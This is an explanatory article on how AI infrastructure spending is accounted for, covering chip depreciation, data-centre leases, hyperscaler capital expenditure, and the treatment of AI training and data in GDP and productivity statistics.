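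Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, is the best-known critic of the longer lives. In late 2025 he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028. Spending has grown since then, and the four companies plan to spend about $730bn in 2026. If two thirds of that goes on servers and networking, which is roughly the share at Alphabet and Microsoft, a three-year life would add about $160bn of depreciation on those purchases across 2027 and 2028.

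The critics argue that a three-year-old chip may be worth little even if it still works, because each new generation of chips does more work for the same money and electricity. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

The physical evidence favours the companies. Zeoli (2026) notes in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's and Microsoft's clouds kept renting out several older kinds of Nvidia chip until seven to nine years after their launch. Operators of Delta, a research supercomputer, replaced only six of 1,056 newer chips, or less than 1% a year. But a chip that a cloud company still offers after eight years may be earning very little. Old chips have also been easy to rent out during a shortage, and that could change.

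Zeoli thinks a chip earns most of its money early in its life, which companies ignore when they record the same depreciation every year. If the imaginary cloud company's $18bn of servers lost 35% of their remaining value each year, the first year's depreciation should be $6.3bn. That is about the same as spreading the cost evenly over three years, even if the servers went on working for six years or longer. On this view, current reported profits are too high, as the critics say, even though the companies are right that the chips last.

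Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies' estimates on other grounds. A machine's useful life is how long a particular company expects to keep it, so two companies can reasonably give different estimates for the same chip. Resale value matters too. A company that buys $18bn of servers and sells them for half that after three years has the same $3bn yearly depreciation charge as one that scraps them after six years. Companies also have to explain any mistake to investors. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920m in charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

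Cooper is more worried about what happens when a company changes its estimate of useful life. The company leaves past years uncorrected and spreads the remaining cost over the new remaining life. If the imaginary cloud company cut its estimate from six years to three after two years, it would have to charge the remaining $12bn in the third year alone, four times the previous annual charge. A sudden jump in a cloud company's costs could therefore come from earlier estimates rather than anything it bought that year.

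In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal (2026) separates three questions that the dispute tends to mix up: whether companies spread the cost of chips too slowly, whether they spend enough to keep up with competitors, and whether the investment earns more than it costs to finance. Evidence that old chips still run mainly helps answer the first question. But it may be the most useful evidence in the debate for estimating how much computing capacity exists, because a chip with no remaining book value can still train models.

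### Leases and separate companies

Capital expenditure counts a server's full price at purchase, so the server's assumed life does not affect it. The assumed life of a leased building can have a large effect on capital expenditure, because accountants use it when classifying the lease.

Accountants treat a finance lease much like buying the asset with borrowed money. Any other lease is an operating lease, like the ordinary rental of an office. One test is whether the lease covers most of the building's remaining life, which accountants often take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease on a data centre that should last 15 years passes, so it is a finance lease. If the data centre should last 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of its life and will usually be an operating lease.

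In July 2026 Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. As a result, more of its leases count as operating leases, which it leaves out of capital expenditure, rather than finance leases, which it includes. Microsoft (2026) told analysts on its earnings call that the change lowered its expected capital expenditure for 2026 to about $175bn, with no other change in its investment plans. The trade publication BTW Media gives the earlier forecast as roughly $190bn. In October Microsoft lowered its forecast again, to $170bn, because suppliers were late delivering capacity. Reclassification therefore explains about $15bn of the roughly $20bn fall, and delays explain the other $5bn. An analyst who compared only the first and last forecasts might mistake the whole fall for a cut in Microsoft's plans.

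Leases of either kind reach the balance sheet only once they begin. Until then, the company discloses the future payments in a note. In June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1bn of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7bn a year earlier. Meta had $279bn, according to BTW Media, up $96bn in three months. It signed about $68bn more in July. Some of Meta's leases will not start until 2036, so the increase does not measure how much capacity it added in those months.

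The amounts also include interest. On Microsoft's existing finance leases, interest makes up about a quarter of the payments still due. If interest made up the same share of the $329.1bn, Microsoft would record about $245bn of assets when the leases began.

A technology company can keep a data centre out of its figures for longer by using a separate financing vehicle, a new company set up by outside investors. The vehicle borrows money, builds the data centre and leases it to the technology company, which may own a minority share. Under US rules, the technology company must include the vehicle in its accounts only if it both directs the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from the vehicle. Otherwise, the technology company records any share it owns as an investment, and the vehicle's buildings and debts stay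 off its balance sheet.

Meta owns 20% of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which together are expected to cost $41bn. Its share is $8.2bn, and Fitzgerald could not tell whether even that would appear in Meta's capital expenditure. The other $32.8bn will not. Meta starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029, so for several years a total based on its capital expenditure will miss money that builders are spending on data centres for Meta.

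Johannesson, in *A Look At Litigation Risks From Financing The AI Buildout*, warns that arrangements like these can create a gap between how a company presents a project in its accounts and how much it stands to lose. An estimate of how many data centres are under construction should add the vehicles' building costs to the technology companies' capital expenditure but leave out the later rent, for the same reason as with the imaginary lab.

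### Capital expenditure in 2026

The four largest spenders recorded more than $210bn of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 and more than $515bn in the first nine months. Fitzgerald's count gives the following figures.

| $ billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Company forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
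| Total | 210.2 | 720–740 |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same third-quarter figures for Alphabet and Microsoft. The annual total is nearly three times the 2024 total, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). All four companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks their combined spending will probably reach $1tn.

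The companies define capital expenditure differently. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when it begins. Meta (2026) counts only the principal, the part of each payment that reduces the debt, in the year it makes the payment. For a $15bn finance lease over 15 years at 4.5% interest, Microsoft would add $15bn to its first-year figure and Meta about $0.7bn. Amazon's forecast covers cash spending, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon also includes finance leases. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid $115.9bn in cash for property and equipment and took on another $24.6bn through finance leases.

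These differences matter most when comparing companies. They matter less for the growth of a single company's spending if its definition and mix of leases stay the same, which Microsoft's did not.

The total is a good guide to how fast these companies are adding computing capacity, but it includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI models. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1bn of the company's $78.7bn of spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went on its shops and deliveries. About two thirds of Microsoft's capital expenditure goes on short-lived equipment, mostly processors, and some of that equipment runs ordinary business software. The total leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave, SpaceX and the Chinese technology companies, as well as most of the cost of the financing vehicles. It is a poor guide to how the spending affects US output, because many of the servers are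 imported.

Total AI spending across companies doesn't directly measure the growth of computing. Microsoft said that higher component prices had pushed up its spending, so part of the increase bought no extra capacity. The total also doesn't separate research compute from inference compute.

Capital expenditure is more useful for judging whether the boom can pay for itself. Free cash flow, the cash a company has left after its operations and capital expenditure, fell from $209bn to $62bn for the four companies combined over the year to September 2026. Amazon's went from $14.8bn to −$42.4bn. The companies can slow this decline by leasing more data centres instead of buying them, which spreads the payments over many years, so free cash flow could recover even while they kept adding computing at the same rate.

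## How AI training enters GDP

Statisticians apply different rules to much of this spending when they calculate GDP. They treat research and software as gross fixed capital formation however a company accounts for them, so a lab that expenses all its training, and shows no investment on its balance sheet, can still be a large investor in the national accounts. In principle, a lab's choice between expensing and capitalising therefore has no effect on GDP. It may affect the figures in practice, because statisticians learn about research mostly by asking companies, which answer from their accounts.

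### Assets valued at what they cost

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates US GDP. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Economy*, three of its economists, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), give the example of a telecoms company that wants customer-service software with AI in it. If the company pays a software firm $100 to write the program, the purchase counts as investment and GDP rises by $100. If it uses its own staff instead, and their work is worth $50 as research and $50 as programming, GDP also rises by $100. The company's own accounts could look quite different in the two cases, because accountants record purchased assets more readily than those made in-house.

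In another example, a software firm pays $25 for three months' use of an AI coding assistant and sells the program it writes for $100. GDP rises by $100, not $125, because the price of the program already includes the $25. The $25 counts as intermediate consumption because the firm uses up the service within the year.

Statisticians value a bought asset at its price. A model that a lab makes for itself has no sale price, so they add up the costs of making it: wages, goods and services bought for the work, depreciation of the equipment used, and a return on the money tied up in that equipment. The return matters for labs that own chips. The imaginary lab's research computing expense was $1.5bn a year lower when it owned its servers than when it rented them. Adding a $1.5bn return on the servers closes the gap, so the lab's investment in the national accounts is the same either way.

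Valuing assets at cost is practical but gives little indication of what they are worth. A $1bn training run that fails adds as much to GDP as a $1bn run that produces the best model on the market.

### Three ways to record the lab's $9bn

We return to the imaginary lab's third year. To keep the sums simple, we assume that its customers are households, all its suppliers are in its country, and the $4bn it spends on serving customers goes entirely to suppliers.

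In the first case, statisticians recognise no asset. The lab's output is its $10bn of sales, and it uses $11bn of bought services to produce them: $4bn for serving customers, $6bn for training compute and $1bn for data. Its value added, meaning output minus intermediate consumption, is −$1bn. Value added includes wages, so subtracting the $2bn paid to staff leaves a deficit of $3bn, the same as the loss the lab reported to its shareholders.

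Under the 2008 System of National Accounts, the lab also produces assets for its own use. The experiments count as research, valued at $4.5bn of compute plus $1.8bn of staff time. The final training run creates software, valued at $1.5bn of compute plus $0.2bn of staff time. The rented compute is still an input that the lab uses up, but its cost is included in the value of the new assets. For a database that a company builds itself, however, the rules count the cost of arranging the data but not the cost of acquiring it.

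The 2025 System of National Accounts also counts the data as an asset. The $0.6bn licence for publishers' archives is a purchased asset because it runs for three years. The $0.4bn of examples written by outside specialists is an asset the lab produced with bought-in help.

| Third year, $ billion | No training assets | 2008 System | 2025 System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 10 | 10 | 10 |
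| Investment in research | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Investment in software | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Investment in data | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| GDP | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| of which the lab's value added | −1 | 7 | 8 |
| of which its suppliers' value added | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The 2008 column uses a strict reading of the rules on data. The 2008 System values a ready-made database at its market price, including its contents, so a statistician could count the licence as a purchased database. The written examples could count as a cost of making the software. With both changes, the 2008 total would also be $19bn. For a lab like this one, moving from the 2008 rules to the 2025 rules changes GDP by at most $1bn, while first recognising research and software as investment changed it by $8bn.

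The last column is also consistent with the restated profit from the perpetual inventory method. Subtracting $2bn of wages from the lab's $8bn of value added leaves a surplus of $6bn. Deducting $1.75bn of depreciation on earlier training gives $4.25bn, the profit the lab would report if it capitalised training and the stock lost half its value each year.

If the customers were businesses, the $10bn would be intermediate consumption and would reach GDP only through whatever they sold. The $9bn of investment would not change.

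The cloud company's $18bn of servers also counts as investment, on top of the lab's $9bn. GDP includes both the servers and the rent that pays for them by design, because it is a gross figure that counts everything produced in a period without subtracting the wear on existing equipment. Net domestic product subtracts depreciation, which removes the full $18bn over the servers' six years.

### What the 2025 System changes

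The 2025 edition treats data as something a company produces. According to the Eurostat-IMF task team's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, a 2024 draft guide for statisticians, the 2008 drafters thought of data simply as information, which exists before anyone records it. They left the cost of data out of the value of databases because they feared counting knowledge itself as an asset. The 2025 definition covers only information that someone has observed and recorded digitally and that brings an economic benefit in production.

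Countries can report AI systems on a separate line within computer software. This doesn't change GDP, because the line only splits a total that statisticians already compile. It would help anyone trying to measure AI investment, but the new edition encourages, rather than requires, countries to fill it in.

The IMF's *Digitalisation*, a draft of the new edition's chapter on the digital economy, tells statisticians to value training data separately from the model, since the data may have other uses. If a lab assembled the data for one AI program and can't use it again, statisticians may include the cost of the data in the cost of the program. Bought data is an asset if the buyer has general rights to use it for more than a year. Otherwise it is a service that the buyer uses up.

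The task team doubts that most digital content, such as videos and emails, is data in this sense, so publishers' archives may not be data either. A newspaper article might instead be part of a literary original, which is a separate category of asset. A three-year licence to use an archive is investment under either classification.

Rented compute normally counts as intermediate consumption, as the lab's $6bn does in the table. But if a user rents a dedicated server on a long-term contract and bears the operating risk, statisticians treat the user as the server's owner and the contract as a loan to buy it. If the imaginary lab had such a contract, the $18bn of servers would count as the lab's investment instead of the cloud company's, and the country's total investment in servers would not change.

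A fixed asset has to be useful in production for more than a year. Statisticians usually apply this rule to types of product, so a company's cars count as investment and its pencils don't, however long each one lasts. Labs replace some models within months, so applying the rule to each model separately would exclude the whole $1.7bn final run from investment.

The approach to data is similarly relaxed. Unless a country has good evidence on how much of its data lasts less than a year, the task team recommends counting all the data that organisations produce for themselves as investment and assuming an average life of five years. According to the draft chapter, this overstates value added, but the overstatement is acceptable because the method captures the stock of data.

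The chapter is less convincing when it suggests assuming a long life for AI software, on the grounds that a program can improve with use at no cost. That is hard to reconcile with how quickly labs retire their models. Assuming a long life would not change GDP, because depreciation is not deducted from GDP, but would overstate the stock of AI software and net domestic product.

### When countries will switch

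In 2025, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) approved a resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025*, recommending that member states consider the new edition. Countries make their own plans for implementing it. The IMF's *SNA/BPM Implementation Planning Playbook* (2026), written to help them, describes the change as complex and likely to take years, so the OECD's date of about 2030 for comparable figures looks reasonable.

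Some countries already estimate investment in data. Statistics Canada has done so since 2019, according to a conference abstract, *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025). The UN Statistics Division expects the addition of data to be one of the changes with a larger effect on GDP, so a country's recorded investment will jump when it adopts the new rules. Statisticians normally recalculate earlier years on the new basis, but a forecaster who joins an old series to a new one could mistake the jump for an investment boom.

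### How company accounts reach the statistics

BEA bases its estimates of business research mainly on annual surveys by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, so a lab's accounting affects those estimates. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), three economists at the Bank of Italy, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that renting computers for research counts as investment only if the company records it as research.

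Suppose the imaginary lab's finance department records the $4.5bn of compute for experiments as general infrastructure and leaves it out of its survey answers. Measured GDP falls from $19bn to $14.5bn, although the lab has done the same work. Conversely, a lab that counted the cost of answering free users' questions as research would raise measured investment with spending that creates no lasting asset.

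Capitalising training costs can also cause measurement errors. If the lab moved the cost of its final run from research expense to the balance sheet, a survey of research expense would no longer pick it up. The cost should then be counted as in-house software, but statisticians often estimate that from the wages of the people who write it. They multiply the number of staff in the relevant occupations by average pay and by the share of time spent on the work, then add a mark-up for other costs. This method will miss most of the cost of an AI model, which is made largely by renting machines. The lab's final run cost $1.7bn, of which staff time was $0.2bn, so even if the mark-up doubled the staff cost, the estimate would be only $0.4bn.

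Data has the same problem. Company accounts don't treat data that companies produce themselves as an asset, so statisticians can't simply ask companies how much they invested in it. The task team recommends the wage method, with a mark-up taken from the computing and information industries. If 1,000 people earn $150,000 each and spend 40% of their time producing data, their labour cost is $60m, and a mark-up that doubles it gives an estimated investment of $120m. Under this method, a lab that used $300m of compute to generate artificial training data with a handful of staff would show almost no investment in data.

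### Research or software

Training a model is both research and software development, but the same cost must not be counted under both. Under the *Frascati Manual*, the OECD's guide to research statistics, work counts as research if it is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Novel and unproven features therefore help training qualify as research, and so as investment, in the national accounts, although the same features keep a model off the balance sheet under FASB's new software rule.

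GDP is the same whichever heading a cost goes under, as long as the cost is counted only once. Combining a research survey with a wage-based estimate of software can count the same cost twice. The survey would include the $1.8bn that the lab paid its research staff. If a statistician also assumed that these staff spent half their time programming, and doubled the result to allow for other costs, the software estimate would include another $1.8bn for the same people. Statisticians try to remove this overlap, but they need to know how researchers divide their time, and researchers in an AI lab may not know.

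The split between creating new programs and buying existing ones matters more to people studying AI than to people studying GDP. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that the UK and the EU combine research on software with ordinary copies of software, so nobody can separate the two in their figures.

### Training in one country for use in another

If the imaginary lab is American and rents its $6bn of training compute from a data centre in Canada, it still invests $9bn. But the US has imported $6bn of computing services, so the lab's activity adds $13bn to US GDP instead of $19bn. The other $6bn is a Canadian export and goes into Canada's GDP. Statisticians record computing as used where the user's production takes place, wherever the machines are.

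It can be hard to know where the machines are, because cloud companies shift work between sites. The IMF draft suggests tracking payments instead, since they are easier to follow. Payments between branches of the same company are less reliable, because the company sets the price.

A lab can also move ownership of a model to another country. If the lab trained at home and then sold its research and the finished model to an Irish subsidiary for their $8bn cost, the US would record an $8bn export. US investment would fall from $9bn to $1bn, with GDP unchanged at $19bn. Ireland would record $8bn of investment and $8bn of imports, which cancel out in its GDP. In later years, the subsidiary's sales would count towards Irish GDP, although the training took place in the US. Transfers like this also explain the fall in Irish research investment in 2024, so differences between countries' recorded investment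 in research or AI software partly reflect their tax rules.

### Imports and the boom of 2025

International trade in chips is much larger than trade in models. To calculate GDP, statisticians add consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. A $100 server made in Mexico and installed in Texas adds $100 to US investment and $100 to US imports, so its net effect on US GDP is zero. The subtraction only removes the $100 that was counted in investment, because the server wasn't produced in the US.

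Carpinelli and colleagues tested the popular claim that AI was carrying the US economy in 2025. They used BEA's figures for investment in computers, other information-processing equipment and software to calculate how much this investment had added to GDP growth, then subtracted the matching imports. Quarterly growth rates in US statistics are annualised, meaning they show the growth over a year if the quarter's pace continued. The 36% in the first quarter was a rise of about 8% on the previous quarter.

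| 2025 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in IT investment, annualised | 36% | 20% | 5% |
| of which computers and related equipment | 104% | 62% | 46% |
| Growth in imports of computers and related equipment | 236% | 47% | 24% |
| GDP growth, annualised | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| IT investment's contribution after imports, percentage points | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Consumer spending's contribution, percentage points | 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

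Before subtracting imports, IT investment contributed more than one percentage point to GDP growth in the first quarter. Imports removed about 70% of that, and less in the next two quarters. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that these investments accounted for about a fifth of GDP growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give nearer 15%. Both shares are large for spending that makes up about 4% of GDP, but far below the 92% that the economist Jason Furman quoted for the first half of the year, which referred to growth in demand, not output.

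The estimate could be too low. Some imported computers go to households or into warehouses, and subtracting them from business investment makes the net figure too small. The import surge in the first quarter suggests that stockpiling mattered then. Nvidia, which dominates the AI chip market, designs its chips in the US and has them made abroad. If a $3m imported server includes $1m for Nvidia's design work, US exports should include that $1m, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the statistics may miss part of such income.

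The category also matches AI spending only loosely. It includes ordinary office computers and software but excludes research and data centre buildings. The study's investment figures would therefore omit most of what a lab spends on training, even when statisticians record it correctly elsewhere. Measuring the output of technology industries instead gave a larger contribution, 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in the first half of the year. That measure includes the services existing machines produce, but also much activity unrelated to AI.

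Once imported servers are running, they add to GDP by producing services. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, with its share of the building, power and cooling, cost about $4.5m in late 2025. Cloud companies listed such racks for rent at $6.6m to $10.1m a year, and running one cost about $0.2m a year. At those prices, rental income would cover the investment in five to nine months. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate about a year, because idle time, discounts and overheads slow repayment. They infer that new data centres could soon add as much to GDP through their services as companies spent building them.

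Whether AI and computing services count directly towards GDP depends on who buys them. A household's chatbot subscription, a foreign company's rental of computing and a lab's research computing all do. A bank's use of a chatbot is intermediate consumption, which isn't counted directly. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that most computing goes to final users because few ordinary businesses had adopted AI. Labs' own accounts give some support for this, since most of Anthropic's computing goes to research. But labs also sell a lot to businesses, and the assumption gets weaker as adoption spreads.

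### The same sums for late 2026

Company spending has since risen sharply. Carpinelli and colleagues counted about $275bn of capital expenditure by eight large technology companies in the first three quarters of 2025. Four of those companies spent nearly twice that amount in the same period of 2026.

The four companies' spending rose from about $114bn to $210bn a quarter in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, the increase is about $380bn, or 1.2% of a US GDP of roughly $31tn. If between half and three quarters of it went to imported equipment or data centres abroad, the rest would have added roughly 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points to US growth over the year. That is similar to the quarterly contributions in 2025, even though the dollar amounts are about twice as large. The true figure could be lower, because higher component prices account for some of the increase and real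 GDP growth excludes price rises. Services from data centres finished since 2025 would add to growth as well.

Training spending is small by comparison. If all of the roughly $50bn that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 went to research computing in the US, it would equal about 0.16% of GDP. If that spending had tripled from the year before, it would have added about 0.1 percentage points to GDP growth. An error in recording the labs' research could therefore badly distort an estimate of AI investment without anyone noticing it in GDP.

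### Looking for AI inside the official figures

The US accounts still have no line for investment in AI, as BEA's *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (2026) confirms. Highfill and colleagues point out that BEA's detailed tables have no category devoted to AI products, although they distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking.

Highfill and colleagues propose a satellite account for AI, a supplementary set of figures consistent with GDP, like those BEA publishes for tourism and the digital economy. Statisticians would pick the relevant products from chip manufacturing, software, computer and data services, and research. They would then estimate what share of each product is AI and trace the output, jobs and pay involved.

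The second step is the hard one. Trade statistics combine AI chips with other chips. Private data firms sell estimates of AI revenue, but these can be expensive. Nvidia's financial reports would cover much of the chip market, but may not separate US from foreign production. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in its 2019 survey, and 2,590 reported some, but it has not asked consistently since. Highfill and colleagues also leave open whether data centre construction belongs in the account, which could change the total a lot. New satellite accounts often take years to develop, and BEA usually needs dedicated funding for them.

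The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) produces comparable estimates of AI investment for every EU member state without a new survey. It takes published figures for things such as software and databases, telecoms equipment, the pay of computing specialists and company training, and multiplies each by an "AI intensity", a coefficient derived from patents, university courses and workforce statistics. If a country invests €100bn in software and the coefficient is 5%, its estimated investment in AI software is €5bn.

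The method's estimates depend heavily on the coefficient, which is based on patents rather than spending, and companies that buy AI may not patent anything. The coefficient can also change a lot. According to the US patent office, the share of patent applications that involve AI rose from 9% to nearly 16% between 2002 and 2018. Using the later share instead of the earlier one would raise an estimate by more than three quarters with no change in spending. A coefficient that is a few years old would badly understate a boom like the current one. The method also includes staff pay and company training, some of which national accounts don't treat as investment, so its totals aren't comparable with GDP figures without adjustment. It seems better suited to ranking countries than to measuring how much they spend.

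### What the statistics still miss

Coyle and Poquiz list measurement gaps along the whole chain from data centres to users, several of which directly concern investment. The data centres that serve one country's AI may be in several others, and trade statistics are not detailed enough to show how much a country depends on foreign machines. Official job categories don't identify the people who build AI systems, which weakens any estimate based on wages.

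Statistical agencies also don't collect figures on which AI services companies buy. Coyle and Poquiz calculate that 20% of firms in a 2023 UK government survey were using or testing AI, and 19% in a 2024 one. Such surveys typically record whether a firm uses AI, so a shop trying out a chatbot counts the same as a bank spending millions. Without knowing how much firms spend, statisticians can't say how much of the labs' output is intermediate consumption.

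Household consumption in GDP also leaves out free use of AI. In May 2025, ChatGPT had some 400 million weekly users and about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan. The cost of serving free users enters GDP only through the prices of what OpenAI sells.

Valuing data at cost misses the increase in a text's value when a better model gets more out of it, because the cost stays the same. Coyle and Poquiz suggest testing how a model's performance changes with different training data, or using prices from data exchanges once these develop. The first method would require labs to reveal their training data, which they usually keep secret.

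Cost becomes an even worse measure of investment when AI does the work. Suppose a company spends $10m a year on programmers who write software for its own use, and then gets the same software from a few staff and an AI tool for $1m. Valued at cost, its investment falls by 90%, although it has as much new software as before. Whether real investment also falls depends on the price index statisticians use.

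## Correcting output and productivity figures for missing investment and falling prices

When a company pays $1m for software that used to cost $10m, its measured investment stays the same if the price index shows software getting 90% cheaper, and falls by 90% if the index shows no change. A better price index would correct that error, but investment figures would still leave out some of what companies spend on putting AI to use. Suppose a hospital group spends $1m on an AI program that writes up patients' notes, and another $4m on training its doctors, rewriting its procedures and tidying its records. Statisticians count the $1m as investment. They treat the $4m, most of it wages, as a cost of caring for patients that year, although the hospital group expects to benefit from it for much longer.

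Missing investment mainly distorts productivity growth, while falling prices mainly distort estimates of how much the AI industry produces. Economists correct for them separately.

### Investment outside the official figures

In papers published in 2005 and 2009, the economists Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel set out the usual way of counting the missing investment. They treat spending as investment if a business makes it to produce more in later years, whether or not it buys a physical asset. This includes spending on research, software, design, brands, staff training and reorganising a company. In the 2009 paper, they estimated that US statistics for 2003 still left out about $800bn of such spending.

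Counting the missing spending as investment raised measured growth in output per worker. It also lowered growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital, because the added capital accounted for some of what had been counted as productivity growth.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, and Luiss Business School in Rome now apply this framework to 29 economies that produce 57% of world GDP. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026) estimates that these economies invested over $10tn in intangible assets in 2025, and that official statistics omit about 62% of such investment.

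| Type of intangible | Share of intangible investment, 2023 | Do national accounts treat it as investment? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational capital, such as management methods | over 30% | No |
| Research and development | nearly 21% | Yes |
| Software and databases | about 18% | Yes |
| Brands | about 15% | No |
| Design | 11% | No |

US intangible investment came to 15.6% of GDP in 2025, compared with 10.3% for physical investment. Official figures count research and software, which made up 40% of the intangible total in 2023, so they probably omit investment worth roughly 9% of GDP, or nearly $3tn a year. These estimates depend heavily on conventions. For example, nobody records how much of their time managers spend improving the organisation, so Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed a fifth.

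AI labs contribute little to this gap, because statisticians already try to count their research and software. Most of the gap comes from companies that adopt new technology. WIPO expects AI investment to go first into chips, data centres and power plants, followed by a slower wave as ordinary companies reorganise their data, skills and processes. It finds that this reorganisation is still at an early stage in most industries outside technology.

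### How missing investment bends productivity growth

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out what this does to productivity figures. Their starting point is growth accounting, the standard way of splitting output growth into its sources:

Output growth = capital's share of income × growth in capital + labour's share × growth in labour + total factor productivity growth

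Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and that capital earns 35% of income and labour 65%. Capital accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.65, which leaves 0.95 for productivity.

Unrecorded investment spoils this sum in two places. Output is too low, because it leaves out the new procedures and skills that workers produced this year. Capital is also too low, because it leaves out the procedures and skills of earlier years, which are now helping to produce recorded output. The error in measured productivity growth is therefore

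Measured growth − true growth = (R ÷ Y) × growth in H − (U ÷ Y) × growth in U

Here Y is recorded output, U is this year's unrecorded investment, H is the stock built up from past unrecorded investment, and R is the income that this stock earns. (The formula leaves out a smaller effect, which arises when recorded capital is growing too.)

An imaginary economy can illustrate the two terms. Its workers and machines never change, its true productivity never grows, and it can produce 100 units a year. Each unit of effort put into unrecorded investment lowers that year's recorded output by one unit. The stock of unrecorded investment loses 20% of its value each year, and each unit in it at the start of a year earns 0.3 units that year.

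| Year | Unrecorded investment | Unrecorded stock at year end | Recorded output | Measured productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 98.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 96.6 | −1.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 10.5 | 95.7 | −1.0% |
| 4 | 6 | 14.4 | 97.1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 15.5 | 100.3 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 15.4 | 101.7 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 15.3 | 101.6 | 0.0% |

In the third year, for example, the opening stock of 5.6 adds 1.7 to output and the economy diverts 6 units to unrecorded investment, so recorded output is 100 + 1.7 − 6 = 95.7. During the first three years, unrecorded investment grows much faster than the economy, and productivity seems to fall. From the fourth year, unrecorded investment grows more slowly than the economy or shrinks while the stock keeps adding to output, and productivity seems to surge. True productivity growth is zero throughout. On a graph, recorded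 output dips and then rises above its starting level in a rough J shape, which gives the productivity J-curve its name.

By the seventh year, investment of 3 is just enough to replace what the stock loses. The economy still makes unrecorded investments, but measured growth is right again. The error in growth comes from changes in the amount of unrecorded investment, so a large but steady amount causes little error.

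Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the curve to appear with any technology that spreads through the whole economy and forces businesses to change how they work. Their best-known example is electricity. Factory owners took about a generation to redesign their buildings around it.

### Reading hidden investment from share prices

Because this investment isn't recorded, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from companies' stock market values. If investors value a company at more than the assets on its books, the excess may be the value of assets that the books leave out. They compared the market values of listed US companies from 1961 to 2017 with their total assets and accumulated research spending. Each dollar of total assets was associated with about $1.02 of market value, and each dollar of research spending with $2.40 to $3.00. They attributed the extra value to unrecorded investments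 that accompany research and to the disruption costs of expanding quickly.

This multiplier feeds into a simple formula for how far measured productivity growth falls short:

Shortfall = (multiplier − 1) × investment's share of output × (growth in investment − growth in capital)

If each dollar of software goes with $10 of market value, software investment is 2% of output, and that investment grows five percentage points faster than the capital stock, the shortfall is 9 × 2% × 5%, or 0.9 percentage points a year.

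Research caused almost no error, despite its large multiplier, because research spending had long been growing at about the same pace as capital. For software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed a multiplier of 10 and estimated that measured annual productivity growth was 0.86 percentage points too low by the end of 2016. Computer hardware had already reached the later part of the curve and companies were buying it more slowly, so measured growth in 2016 was about 0.2 points too high.

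In total, the 2018 paper estimated that true US total factor productivity was 22% above the measured level at the end of 2017. The final version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), put the gap due to software and hardware at 15.9%. The size of the revision suggests how much the estimate depends on method.

It also depends on a multiplier for software that they didn't estimate, because they had no company-level data on software and computers. They relied instead on a 2002 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang of about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. In the 2018 paper, software alone accounted for a gap of 18% at a multiplier of 10. By the formula above, that gap would be about 8% at a multiplier of 5 and about 2% at a multiplier of 2.

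Share prices can also be high for reasons other than hidden investment, and monopoly profit is the hardest to deal with. Suppose a company owns $10bn of software and the market values it at $100bn. The extra $90bn might reflect well-trained staff and good procedures, or the company's power to overcharge customers who can't leave. If half of it is monopoly profit, the multiplier is 5.5 rather than 10, and the correction halves. The model rules this out by assuming that companies compete and that investors price shares correctly.

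Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answered this objection by also comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any advantage a company had throughout. The multiplier for research fell from 2.9 to 2.4, still far above one. But the test can't remove the effect of growing market power, and they couldn't run it for software. The WIPO estimates, which count spending and ignore share prices, are better evidence that the missing investment is large. They don't establish how fast it is growing, which is what matters for productivity growth.

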